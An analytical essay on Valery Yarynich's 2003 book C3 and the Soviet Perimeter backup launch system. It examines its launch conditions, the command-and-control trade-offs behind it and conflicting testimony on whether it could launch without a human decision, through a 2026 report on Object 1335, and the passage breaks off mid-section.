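# Valery Yarynich's book "C3" and the Soviet Perimeter system in the debate on automating nuclear retaliation

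## Yarynich, his book and the problem of nuclear command

Valery Yarynich (1937–2012) was a Soviet colonel who spent his career on the systems that carry launch orders to nuclear missiles. In 1959 he joined the newly founded Strategic Rocket Forces, which operates the country's land-based missiles, and he later worked on the General Staff until 1992. He helped design and test command systems, including Perimeter, the Soviet and now Russian backup system for sending launch orders after a nuclear attack. Western writers nicknamed it the Dead Hand. He later did research in Moscow and California. In 2003 the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, published his book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*.

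Specialists use "C3" to mean command, control and communications, meaning the people, procedures and links through which nuclear forces receive orders and report back. Yarynich's subtitle replaces "communications" with "cooperation", which reflects his thesis. He argues that nuclear powers can safely tell one another far more about their C3 than they do, and that doing so would make them all safer.

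He first experienced nuclear command in his twenties, as an officer receiving orders. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he was on the staff of a rocket corps named after the city of Kirov. President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on the evening of 22 October, Washington time. In *On the brink of the abyss in the Urals*, Yarynich (2012) recalled that on 23 October he was ordered to one of the corps's two divisions, where intercontinental missiles that NATO called the SS-7 had only recently gone on combat duty.

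### What kind of source the book is

Bruce Blair, an American scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer, wrote in the preface that the book drew on public material that needed an expert to put it together. Readers can in principle look up the separate facts, but only someone with experience similar to Yarynich's can check his judgement about which of the scattered published statements were true and how they fitted together. Yarynich was also writing to persuade, and about systems he had helped to build.

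Publishing the material took courage, even if it was public, because the subject had been closed for decades and a retired officer who discussed it with foreigners could not know what the authorities would tolerate. The journalist David Hoffman met Yarynich while researching a book on the Cold War arms race. In an obituary column, Hoffman (2012) wrote that Yarynich took personal risks to break down the secrecy, and that his appeals for openness often met with disbelief.

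The book was hard to find for years. Dill (2015), in *C3*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, reported that Blair had lent his copy to colleagues, who scanned it and put the whole text online. Researchers still rely on it. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, cites it alongside an official history of the Russian defence ministry directorate that looks after nuclear warheads. Such citations suggest that specialists respect the book, but a later writer who agrees with Yarynich about some detail of Soviet command may simply have got it from him.

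### Half an hour

Every nuclear command system has to work within a very short time, as a timeline with round numbers illustrates. At minute zero a country launches a large missile attack on a rival. The rival's satellites detect the heat of the engines within a minute or two, and its ground radars detect the warheads perhaps ten or fifteen minutes later, as they come over the horizon. Missiles from another continent land at about minute thirty, but missiles from a submarine near the coast may land in ten minutes or so, before the radars have confirmed the larger attack. Before the missiles land, officers have to check the data, find the country's leader, explain the situation and get a decision, and the order has to reach the launch crews, which leaves the leader only minutes to think.

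One choice is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. The missiles leave before the attack can destroy them, and the order travels over an intact command network. But the decision to fire depends entirely on the sensors. If, purely for illustration, the chance of a real attack in any given year is one in a thousand and the chance of a false alarm that convinces the duty officers is one in fifty, only one in 21 convincing alarms would be real. A leader who fired on every convincing alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about 95 percent of the time.

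The alternative is retaliation after ride-out, which means firing only after the attack has landed. A government is much less likely to misread nuclear explosions on its own territory than dots on a screen. But the missiles must then survive the attack, as must the people authorized to order their launch and the links that carry the order. An attacker may therefore attempt a decapitation strike instead of trying to destroy every missile. Such a strike aims to kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation, and it could leave hundreds of missiles intact with nobody able to fire them. Fear of a decapitation strike pushes a government back towards launch on warning, so a weak command system endangers both sides.

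Engineers of command systems therefore pursue both positive control, the assurance that an authorised launch order will be carried out, and negative control, the assurance that no weapon is launched by accident or without authority. Almost any measure that strengthens one makes the other somewhat harder to maintain.

A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off between preventing wrongful launches and ensuring retaliation. A country has five command posts, any one of which can issue a valid launch order. Each has a 30 percent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, and a one in 1,000 chance per year of issuing a wrongful order in peacetime. The chance that at least one post survives is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single post. But the yearly chance of a wrongful order is also roughly five times higher, at one in 200. If two posts must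 agree, the chance of two independent wrongful orders in the same year falls to about one in 100,000. However, the chance that enough posts survive to order retaliation also falls, by 36 percentage points to 47 percent. Better equipment reduces this trade-off but does not eliminate it.

In the early Soviet forces, negative control relied largely on storing warheads away from the vehicles meant to carry them. This never changed for bombers, and Podvig finds no indication that they ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board. Missiles that could be kept at high readiness, especially the silo-based ones introduced in the second half of the 1960s, brought different procedures, because a missile that must be able to launch within minutes needs its warhead in place. The safeguard that storage had provided then had to come from the C3 system, Yarynich's field, through codes, locks, procedures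 and crew discipline.

### Putting a number on a command system

Public debate about the nuclear balance has usually compared forces by counting missiles and warheads. In chapter 3, Yarynich sets out a way to include command in the comparison. He feeds data describing the attack, the forces under attack and the command network into a model of how the attack and response would unfold, and calculates the probability that the retaliation reaches a required level.

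A simple example shows why Yarynich would want a probability of this sort rather than the average number of warheads delivered. One system always delivers 50 warheads, while another delivers either 100 or none, with equal chance. Both deliver 50 on average. If the country believes it needs at least 40 warheads to deter an attack, the first system always meets the requirement and the second meets it half the time. If the requirement is 60, the first system never meets it and the second still does half the time. Which system is better therefore depends on the required level, which engineers cannot derive from the equipment because it is a judgement about what would frighten the other side enough.

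All-or-nothing outcomes are typical of command failures. When an attack destroys missiles in their silos, it destroys some and misses others, and the losses average out. When the launch order fails to get through, every missile that was waiting for it stays where it is. Write *c* for the chance that the order reaches the forces, *S* for the number of warheads that survive and *R* for the required number. In the simplest version, where the order reaches everyone or no one and its fate is independent of the losses, the chance of sufficient retaliation is

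*c* × P(*S* ≥ *R*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 200 warheads, each with a 30 percent chance of surviving the attack, and needs 40 for sufficient retaliation. On average 60 survive, and the chance that at least 40 do is better than 99 percent. If the order has a 60 percent chance of getting through, the chance of sufficient retaliation is also about 60 percent. Doubling the arsenal to 400 would leave that chance at about 60 percent, because enough warheads were already almost certain to survive. The average number delivered would still double, from 36 to 72, which would look like a great improvement in a table of forces. Keeping the 200 warheads and raising the reliability of the order to 90 percent would raise the chance of sufficient retaliation to about 90 percent.

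The same arithmetic shows why a backup channel is attractive. If the main network has a 60 percent chance of working after an attack and a separate channel has a 70 percent chance, both fail only 12 percent of the time, so *c* rises to 88 percent. This is true only if the two fail independently. If they share a bunker, a cable or a power supply, one warhead may disable both, and most of the gain is lost.

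A government can also use the result to judge whether launch on warning is worth the risk of false alarms. If riding out an attack gives it an 88 percent chance of sufficient retaliation and launch on warning gives it 95 percent, the policy adds only 7 percentage points, which looks like too little to justify that risk. With a fragile command network, the gap might be 60 points, and generals would have some reason to defend the policy.

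Such figures are not very reliable as forecasts. No command network has ever been through a large nuclear attack, so the value of *c* is partly a guess, and in the simple version above any error in it directly affects the result. The calculation also assumes independence, which an intelligent attacker would work hard to undermine. The method is more reliable for comparing two designs or two launch policies. An analyst can run both through the same model with the same doubtful inputs, and if one does better across the whole plausible range, the exact values matter less.

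### What could be shared

Yarynich's thesis follows closely from this method. If deterrence depends on the command system as much as on the missiles, a government that can count its rival's silos but knows nothing of its rival's C3 cannot fully assess the rival's deterrent. It may believe that a decapitation strike would succeed when it would not. It may also think the rival is readier to launch than it is, and shorten its own reaction time in response. Secrecy about a strong retaliatory system is especially hard to justify, because a system cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists.

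In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had already exchanged papers on nuclear command and control, and Yarynich had helped draft the Soviet reply. He judged the exchange worthless to both sides. The subject was urgent that year. In August the organisers of a coup cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from the outside world at his holiday house in Crimea, and foreign governments had no good way to tell who held the president's part in a launch order. Yarynich's verdict on the papers carries some weight because he helped write one of them, but he was also arguing for a much more ambitious exchange. His verdict suggests that willingness to swap documents is not enough, because officials who have not agreed beforehand on what they may disclose will tend to write only what cannot get them into trouble.

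In Chapter 6, Yarynich tries to supply that agreement. Broadly, he would allow open discussion of the principles on which command systems work, including how they guard against mistaken launch and withstand attack, but keep secret the details that could help someone defeat them. For example, a rival could be told that missiles will not fire without a code, which gives it no advantage and may reassure it, but the code itself would stay secret. The book follows the same policy by explaining Perimeter's logic publicly without giving anyone the means to interfere with it.

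The line is harder to draw in practice than in theory. A description of how a system behaves after an attack states a principle, but an attacker with good engineers may be able to use it to choose what to hit first. Such descriptions are also hard to verify. Satellites can count silos but cannot confirm a procedure or a piece of software, so a government might describe safeguards it does not have.

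Openness does not benefit all countries equally. A country whose command system would probably survive a decapitation strike gains by letting its rivals know, but one whose system would probably collapse has good reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would show its rivals that such a strike could work. Once the countries with robust systems begin to talk, silence starts to look like an admission of weakness, so governments that doubt their own systems have a motive to prevent the conversation from starting. Yarynich's case for openness is strongest between countries that have already made sure they can retaliate, and it gives the others a reason to do that work before they talk.

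He went on arguing it for the rest of his life, by then as part of a campaign to take American and Russian missiles off high alert. A standard objection is that in a crisis both countries would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first would be tempted to strike. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars*, a study connected with an article in *Foreign Affairs*, answered this objection with a hundred simulated wars. Yarynich was one of its American and Russian co-authors. People for Nuclear Disarmament NSW, an Australian campaign group, credits him with a crucial role in the work and says it proved the objection incorrect, which is too strong a claim. Simulations can show that under some force structures and alert rules neither side gains much by racing, and this is a useful answer to the claim that a race is inevitable. They do not establish whether two frightened governments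 would see their position as the modellers did. Hoffman noted that when Yarynich died in December 2012, both countries still had missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order.

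## How Perimeter works in Yarynich's account

Yarynich's chronology of Perimeter begins with a government decision of 30 August 1974. In March 1982 engineers finished flight-testing its command missile, which carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order in flight. The system went on combat duty in January 1985, and Russian officials acknowledged it only in 1999.

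Soviet launch policy explains the origin of Perimeter better than Ronald Reagan's presidency or the American Pershing II missiles do. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, dates the Soviet reliance on riding out an attack before retaliating to the early 1970s. A force that plans to do this needs a way to pass on the order after the attack. The project began before Reagan took office in 1981 and before the first Pershing II missiles, which Soviet planners feared as a decapitation weapon, reached West Germany in late 1983, though both may have given Moscow reasons to finish the system.

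### A slow backup to a fast network

Signal-A, the main system for sending launch orders, delivers them to the launchers within 30 seconds, so commanders don't need a slower system while it works. But it depends on links that might not survive an attack, and a country that plans to fire second has to assume it will lose many of them.

From an altitude of, say, 1,000 kilometres, a command missile's transmitter has a direct line of sight to everything within roughly 3,300 kilometres. A launcher within that range needs only a working receiver to get the order, even if the cables and relay stations on the ground have been destroyed. This is slow because the missile has to fly across a very large country. Yarynich says the order takes 35 to 40 minutes to reach the farthest missiles, at least 70 times as long as Signal-A needs.

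Podvig uses the name Perimeter more narrowly than most writers do. He treats it as one of many communication systems that can deliver a launch order, and he treats the rule that lets a reserve command post act without the leadership as part of Soviet nuclear command as a whole. Yarynich describes the rule and the missiles together. On Podvig's reading, if Russia scrapped its command missiles, the rule would remain and a surviving command post would send its order by some other route.

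### From crisis to launch

The sequence begins in a crisis, when officers move to a hardened radio centre where they are meant to survive even if their leaders are killed. At this stage they have no power to launch anything.

The leadership then decides whether to send a preliminary authorisation, which permits a surviving command post in advance to issue a launch order if set conditions are met. People make this decision too, although equipment carries the message. Podvig, who calls the authorisation the preliminary command, writes that the leadership would normally issue it only after the early-warning system had detected a missile attack. This timing limits the risk because the authorisation need last only until it is clear whether warheads have landed, whereas one sent at the start of a crisis might stay in force for days.

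Machines do the next part of the work. Sensors register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, if there are any, and the communications equipment shows whether the centre can still reach the leadership. The crew may act only if all of the following are true:

- it has received the preliminary authorisation;
- it has lost all contact with the leadership;
- it has reliable sensor evidence of nuclear explosions.

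The decision then returns to the crew. Yarynich stresses that the system cannot prepare a launch order without them. In engineers' terms, Perimeter is therefore automated, meaning that machines prepare the action and a person decides, although other writers have described it as fully automatic.

Once the crew has acted, the rest can be automatic. The command missiles take off and broadcast the order, and the missiles that receive it can fire without their local crews. Podvig confirms this for surviving missiles in silos. He adds that later versions also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers, all of which still need people to operate them.

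The design therefore moves human judgement from the launchers to the top leadership and the crew in the radio centre. If that crew makes the wrong decision, nobody at a silo can correct it.

### Two alarms

Suppose satellites report an American attack that has not happened. The leader has a few minutes to decide, cannot tell whether the report is true, and sends the preliminary authorisation. Half an hour later, no warheads have landed. The sensors have registered no explosions and the radio centre is still in contact with Moscow. Only one of the three conditions the crew needs has been met, so it does nothing and the system resets.

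In a real decapitation strike, the leader receives the same report and sends the same authorisation. Warheads then destroy the main command posts. The sensors register the explosions and the crew tries but fails to reach the leadership, so all the conditions are met. The crew prepares the order, and the command missiles carry it to the surviving forces. The leader does not have to know whether the alarm is real, because the events of the next half-hour determine whether the crew sends the order.

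The conditions also mean that Perimeter helps against a decapitation strike only if somebody at the top has had time to authorise the crew to act. If missiles from a nearby submarine killed the leaders first, the crew would have lost contact and would have evidence of explosions, but it would lack permission. A government worried about this could send the authorisation earlier in a crisis, but the permission would then be in force for longer.

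### How the conditions could mislead

Requiring several conditions protects against a mistaken launch only to the extent that the conditions are independent. In a hypothetical case, the leadership has sent its authorisation during a tense week and not yet withdrawn it. A Soviet warhead then explodes by accident at a storage site close to a communications hub. The sensors detect a nuclear explosion, and because the explosion also wrecks the hub, the radio centre can no longer reach Moscow. All the conditions for the crew to prepare a launch order are now met, even though nobody has attacked the country.

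Some made-up numbers show how much a common cause matters. Suppose that while an authorisation is in force, the chance of misleading evidence of an explosion is one in 1,000, and the chance of losing all contact for some innocent reason is one in 100. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 100,000. If whatever produces the misleading evidence also cuts the links half the time, the chance of both rises to one in 2,000, fifty times as high.

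Designers could guard against the storage accident by requiring explosions at several distant places. But an enemy might need only a few warheads to kill the leadership, so a stricter test could leave the crew unable to respond to a real attack. The stricter test also would not show who had attacked, because sensors that detect a flash or a shock wave cannot identify the country that caused it. A Chinese strike on the Soviet Union could satisfy the conditions as well as an American one. Whether the response would hit the right country would depend on target plans made in advance.

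### The false order of the mid-1970s

On page 208 Yarynich describes a failure at the preliminary authorisation stage. In the mid-1970s, about a decade before Perimeter went on duty, a malfunction sent a false preliminary order from the command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Only one duty officer began to carry it out. In Podvig's retelling, one missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the order as an error.

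The order could not have launched a missile by itself, because it only prepared the forces for a launch order that might follow. Podvig counts the episode among the examples of operators acting reasonably. It is encouraging evidence about negative control, but less encouraging about positive control. The officer who obeyed responded as a genuine order would have required. If the others had been as sceptical of a genuine order, much of the force would have been slow to prepare.

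It is also doubtful how far the good result would carry over to Perimeter. The officers of the mid-1970s were at peace, so a sudden order to prepare for war looked odd. A false authorisation during a serious crisis would look much more plausible. Most of the people who caught the error were in the missile divisions that received the order. When a command missile broadcasts to silos that can fire without their crews, officers in the divisions have no chance to question the order. The crew in the radio centre would have to catch the mistake, but by definition it is allowed to act only when there is no one left to consult.

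### A reason to wait

Yarynich claims that Perimeter makes both a mistaken launch and a failure to retaliate less likely, although reducing one risk usually increases the other. With Perimeter, a leader faced with an uncertain warning can send the authorisation and wait, trusting that retaliation will follow if the attack proves real.

A little algebra shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the attack is real, and *d* the amount by which firing at once raises the chance of retaliation. Assume that the leader regards a war begun by mistake as exactly as bad as a real attack left unanswered. Firing at once then makes sense only if *p* × *d* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

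*p* > 1 / (1 + *d*).

If waiting lowers the chance of retaliating by 60 percentage points, as in the earlier example of a fragile network, the leader should fire on any warning that seems more than about 63 percent likely to be real. If a good backup reduces that loss to 7 points, the threshold rises to about 93 percent. Most people would consider a mistaken war far worse than an unanswered attack, which raises both thresholds, but the backup still makes waiting easier to justify.

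The argument is sound within limits, and it applies to any reliable way of retaliating late. It requires the leader to know about the system, trust it, and stay calm enough for such reasoning to matter. Yarynich knew the equipment very well, but he could not know from that experience how a frightened general secretary would behave. A leader who thinks of the preliminary authorisation as the safe choice may also send it on weaker evidence than would ever have justified a launch. Each time, the country enters a period in which an accident like the one in the storage-site example could start a war. Perimeter lowers the overall risk of a mistaken launch only if it removes more risk by preventing hasty launches than it adds through these extra authorisations, and we cannot determine that from the design alone.

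### Thompson's version

In September 2009 the journalist Nicholas Thompson brought Perimeter to a much larger audience with an article in *Wired*. In a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009) that month, he explained the system as a chain of if/then steps. In a crisis, somebody in the defence ministry turns the system on. It then checks for evidence of a nuclear hit on the Soviet Union. If it finds any, it tries to contact the ministry. If it gets through, it shuts off, but if it can't, the ability to launch passes to "some junior official in a bunker".

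These are Yarynich's conditions in a different order, and they lead to the same result in both of the alarms described earlier. The main difference is who does the checking. Thompson has the system look for explosions and test the links before a person comes in at the end, whereas in the book an authorised crew is waiting from the start and uses the instruments to establish whether it may act. Thompson's "turn it on" also suggests that the leadership starts a machine, when its part is closer to delegating authority to a group of officers. Retellings simplified the account further. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, summarised the *Wired* account as putting retaliation in the hands of "a single man" in a hidden bunker with a launch button.

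Thompson also argued that Perimeter was meant for restraint, and more boldly than the dates alone would justify. He thought the Soviet Union had built it to restrain itself, not as a classic deterrent. Leaders who saw what might be an American attack, or might be a flock of geese, would not feel that they had to respond within ten minutes. He thought that on balance the system had made the world safer. His agreement with Yarynich is not independent confirmation, however, because he had spoken with Yarynich at length for the article and for a book, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

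The interviewer, Guy Raz, was doubtful because the United States had publicised its planned missile defences as a deterrent, and it seemed odd that the Soviet Union would hide Perimeter. Thompson answered that Soviet officials were so secretive that they had not told their own arms negotiators, that disclosure might have helped the Americans disable or trick the system, and that it was not meant to deter them. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter went on duty, had not heard of it from the American side either.

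Secrecy fits the idea that Perimeter was meant to encourage restraint, because only Soviet leaders needed reassurance, and they could know about the system while the rest of the world did not. But secrecy fits ordinary Soviet habit just as well, so it is weak evidence of what the builders intended. By keeping Perimeter secret, the Soviet Union also gave up any deterrent effect the system might have had on Washington.

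The closest American parallel Thompson identified was the airborne command post, which could have ordered retaliation after Washington was destroyed. The United States had told the Soviet Union about it. The Air Force kept such an aircraft in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990. From 1967 to 1991 it also had its own command missiles, which were Minuteman missiles fitted with radio transmitters. The two countries' equipment was therefore more alike than one might expect from the name "doomsday machine".

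The United States and the Soviet Union also had to decide who could act if the leader was dead. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved pre-delegation, which gives subordinate commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Preliminary authorisation is similar but narrower in that the leadership grants it for a particular emergency and the crew needs evidence from sensors before acting on it.

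### A small strike

Yarynich admits that retaliation through Perimeter might be small. The order takes 35 to 40 minutes to reach the farthest missiles, and later waves of an attack can keep destroying missiles during that time. Perimeter may therefore make the order more likely to arrive, but fewer missiles may be left to receive it.

In the earlier example of an invented country, an average of 60 out of 200 warheads survive. Suppose a second wave destroys half of the survivors while the order is on its way, leaving an average of 30. Even if the order reaches every remaining warhead, the chance that the required 40 are left is only about 3 percent. If the country needed only 20, the chance would be about 98 percent.

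The argument about restraint also depends on the size of the strike, because a leader will be willing to wait only if the later retaliation seems sufficient. A leader who believes that twenty warheads on American cities would deter any president has little reason to fire on warning. A general who insists on destroying American missile silos and bomber bases needs a much larger and faster strike. For that purpose, Perimeter would be a poor substitute for launching through Signal-A before the first warheads landed.

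## What other witnesses and documents show

The most important claim in Yarynich's account is that Perimeter cannot launch anything until a crew decides to act. This claim is also the hardest to check from outside, because foreign radars can track a missile but cannot show whether an officer in a bunker chose to launch it.

### Blair's article and Yarynich's reply

American newspaper readers learned of the system on 8 October 1993 from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* article (Blair, 1993). It reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984, two months before Perimeter went on combat duty. American intelligence had tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like routine testing.

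According to the article, the exercise began in a simulated war room in Leningrad. The General Staff sent a radio station in the Moscow military district a message containing part of the codes that keep lower ranks from launching without permission. This freed the station to act alone. The station then sent a launch order to a command missile, a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the command missile relayed the order to SS-18 intercontinental missiles in Kazakhstan, and one of them launched toward a target area in Kamchatka.

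Blair's version follows the same logic as Yarynich's book, with permission from the top followed by a broken link and nuclear explosions, but it gives people a different role. A small team has to be present to "carry out certain mechanical procedures", and everything else is automated, including forming the launch order. Blair also wrote that missiles on trucks would fire automatically, whereas Podvig says this only of missiles in silos.

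Yarynich replied in the same newspaper on 1 February 1994, under the title "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". According to *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), he corrected Blair's account by saying that command missiles could indeed launch other missiles without anyone's help, but that people in a protected command post made the final decision.

Blair and Yarynich could agree about every piece of equipment and still disagree about whether the officers make a decision or carry out a mechanical procedure. The answer depends on whether the officers might refuse to turn the key when the lights come on. The 1984 test cannot settle this, because the missiles would have flown the same paths either way. The missiles' tracks, together with what the designers told Blair, are good evidence that a command missile could fire an intercontinental missile by radio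 before the system entered service.

Blair described American pre-delegation as a version of the Russian arrangement, with less technology and more authority for commanders. They could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are nearly the conditions that Perimeter's crew must check. He dated pre-delegation from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed that it was still in force. If Yarynich is right about the crew, the two countries solved the problem in much the same way, by leaving the decision to retaliate to officers.

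### How independent the accounts are

Khodorkovsky names Yarynich as the source of Blair's revelation. Blair cited interviews with several Russians who had designed and operated the system, and said American officials had corroborated key details, so Yarynich was probably not his only informant. But readers cannot tell which details came from whom. Ten years later Blair wrote the preface to Yarynich's book. Where the book agrees with Blair's article, it adds little independent confirmation, because Yarynich may have supplied the same details for both.

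Their disagreement is more informative. Yarynich publicly corrected an ally when staying silent would have been easier. But he had helped build the system, so he had an obvious reason to object when someone called it a doomsday machine.

Much of the later literature also depends on these two men, so it does not independently confirm their accounts. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, gives the same conditions for a launch without the leadership. A note to the chapter says that there is almost no information about Russian command and control, and lists as sources a 1995 book by Blair, two 1994 pieces by Yarynich, and an article by the military writer Steven Zaloga. In 2025 Podvig cited Yarynich's 2003 book for the same conditions.

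Podvig had another informant, Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, the body that supervised weapons programmes. In a 2002 interview, Khromov told him that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Khromov is also Podvig's source for the view that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident. Khromov's account supports Yarynich's picture of designers who took negative control seriously, but it is not evidence of what happened in the bunker.

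The 2001 chapter also differs from Podvig's later view that the preliminary authorisation would normally follow a warning. It says the leader would probably give reserve command posts their permission fairly early in a conflict, and that a preliminary command could come before any warning if the forces were already on high alert. Either would keep the permission in force for longer. Neither account cites an order or regulation.

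### What Soviet officials told BDM

The best evidence from outside this circle comes from BDM, a contractor that interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) includes a conversation of 10 December 1992 with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired colonel-general who had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces and responsible for their control systems. The conversation took place ten months before Blair's article, so Korobushin cannot have been repeating it.

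Korobushin said a system he called Dead Hand was in place "right now". It would automatically launch all the remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every leader and command centre. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command missiles, and nobody would need to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was to be activated only during a crisis.

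At least two other witnesses told BDM much the same. Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) cites Vitalii Kataev, of the Communist Party Central Committee's defence department, and Viktor Surikov alongside Korobushin for the claim that the Soviet Union deployed an automatic trigger for use in crises. Surikov had spent over 30 years building and testing missiles and related systems when Hines interviewed him in September 1993.

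General Andrian Danilevich contradicted them, saying that the Soviet Union had explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted their development. According to Hines and colleagues, he served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the team that wrote its top-secret, three-volume reference work on strategy.

The agreement between Korobushin and Kataev is worth less than it seems, because Korobushin spoke in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, although the BDM team tried to question people separately. Mishulovich wrote up the conversation from notes, so it is risky to rely on the exact wording. The system is described as existing now in one sentence, and in the next it "would have been triggered" by sensors. Korobushin also does not mention a crew. He may have meant that there was none, or thought a few officers in a bunker not worth mentioning.

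The witnesses also differ on what would trigger a launch. Rijmenants (2010), a blogger who summarised Kataev's interview, reports that leaders first had to unblock a mechanism that prevented firing. After that, a flash, a seismic shock, radiation *or* a change in atmospheric density would launch the command missile. Korobushin spoke of a combination of signals. An earthquake could then launch the missile if any one signal were enough, but not if several had to coincide. Two people describing a finished system would probably agree on a detail this basic.

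An abandoned design may explain part of the confusion. According to the 2001 chapter, planners originally meant the leader to activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If its command post then received no order to stop within a set time, the command missiles would launch automatically. A leader who had activated it on a false alarm would have had to cancel in time, and the command post could not have told whether the order was missing because the leader was dead or because a cable was broken. The planners rejected this version because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the sequence. Danilevich's account agrees with this, and Korobushin might have had a later version of the design in mind.

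The interviews partly support Yarynich's account. Every witness who described a working automatic system said that people had to switch it on in a crisis, which is close to the preliminary authorisation he described. But three of them, with long careers in missile forces, missile engineering or their oversight, apparently believed that sensors could then trigger a launch without the crew. Yarynich's statement that the system cannot prepare a launch without its crew may therefore have been true of how the Soviet Union ran the system, but not of everything the equipment could do.

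### The Belyakov memorandum

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department for the defence industry, wrote an internal paper on how to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained that officials had neglected an important proposal for a fully automatic retaliation system. The top leadership would activate the system in a crisis and notify the adversary. Writers also call this proposed system the Dead Hand, which is one reason people confuse it with Perimeter.

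Perimeter had gone on combat duty that January, and Belyakov's job was to know about such projects. Officials do not normally complain that everyone is neglecting a system already in service, so he must have been asking for something that Perimeter did not then provide. He was writing for colleagues rather than for foreigners or historians and had no evident reason to pretend that the Soviet Union lacked an automatic system, which makes the memorandum better evidence on this point than anyone's recollections in the 1990s.

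The proposed notification makes strategic sense. An American president would gain nothing from a decapitation strike if he knew that Soviet missiles would launch even with the leadership dead.

Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the idea lacked support in the leadership and that the command system has never operated in this mode. The first conclusion is sound. The 1985 memorandum cannot establish the second, since Belyakov could not report what his colleagues would decide later. Korobushin was speaking in December 1992, so the memorandum does not directly refute him. It also does not rule out that the equipment had an automatic setting that the leadership had chosen not to use.

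### Kosvinsky Kamen

The possibility of such a setting became news in September 2026. The Danish outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded, published a joint investigation of a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Russian military calls the post Object 1335.

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million military procurement documents, which reporters collected during 2024 from a public database that the Russian authorities kept trying to restrict. The documents contain thousands of orders for Object 1335, beginning in 2018, which included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation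 system* (2026) adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers and that purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021.

Such records are hard to fake in bulk, and they establish that Russia rebuilt the site at great expense, but not how the command post would reach a decision. The investigators relied on published writing by Russian officers for that. Viktor Khalin, a retired major-general, helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. In 2022 he wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023.

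Khalin also wrote, in the newspaper *Veteran Missileman*, that the upgraded system can work in both automated and automatic modes. In automated mode, the crew makes the decision, as in Yarynich's account. In automatic mode, as Khodorkovsky explains, the leadership makes its decision when it selects the mode, and retaliation can then follow without a further decision if the programmed conditions are met.

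Khalin led some of the work, so his account is strong evidence of what engineers built, but it is weaker evidence of policy. He is a retired general praising his own project in a veterans' paper, which gives him some reason to make it sound formidable. He also describes only a capability, and doesn't say whether any Russian leader has ever selected the automatic mode or plans to.

Podvig replied within days that the system had never been switched off, so it could not have been reactivated. He cited a history of the military unit at Kosvinsky Kamen, printed on a poster that the Dossier Center had found. According to the poster, engineers proposed a command post of "absolute" protection in the second half of the 1970s, and construction began in 1982. In his view, the upgrade changed none of the principles of Russian command, and Object 1335 is only one of many reserve command posts. He also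 wrote that the automatic option had already existed in the 1980s.

He put this somewhat differently in 2006, when, according to The Insider, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'" and that the Soviet Union had never built an automatic doomsday machine. In 2026 he wrote that the rules in principle allowed the system to run with no human input after the preliminary command, and that this was not far from the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

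The difference is partly one of definition. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the communication system alone, so an automatic option elsewhere in Soviet command would not contradict his 2006 sentence. But the emphasis did change, from a machine that the Soviet Union never built to an option that it had and did not use. The later wording fits the evidence better, since it is compatible with the accounts of Korobushin and Khalin as well as Belyakov's. It also makes the human decision less secure than Yarynich's readers might suppose, because if the crew's part depends on a setting, a leader can remove it without building anything. Podvig thinks this matters less at a reserve command post than in the assessment of early warning.

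### Did Soviet plans depend on firing early?

Yarynich treats launch on warning as central to both countries' plans. His case for Perimeter depends on this, because a backup can relieve the pressure to fire early only if that pressure exists. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* reproduces Yarynich's remark about the system from a 2009 interview with Thompson: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military."

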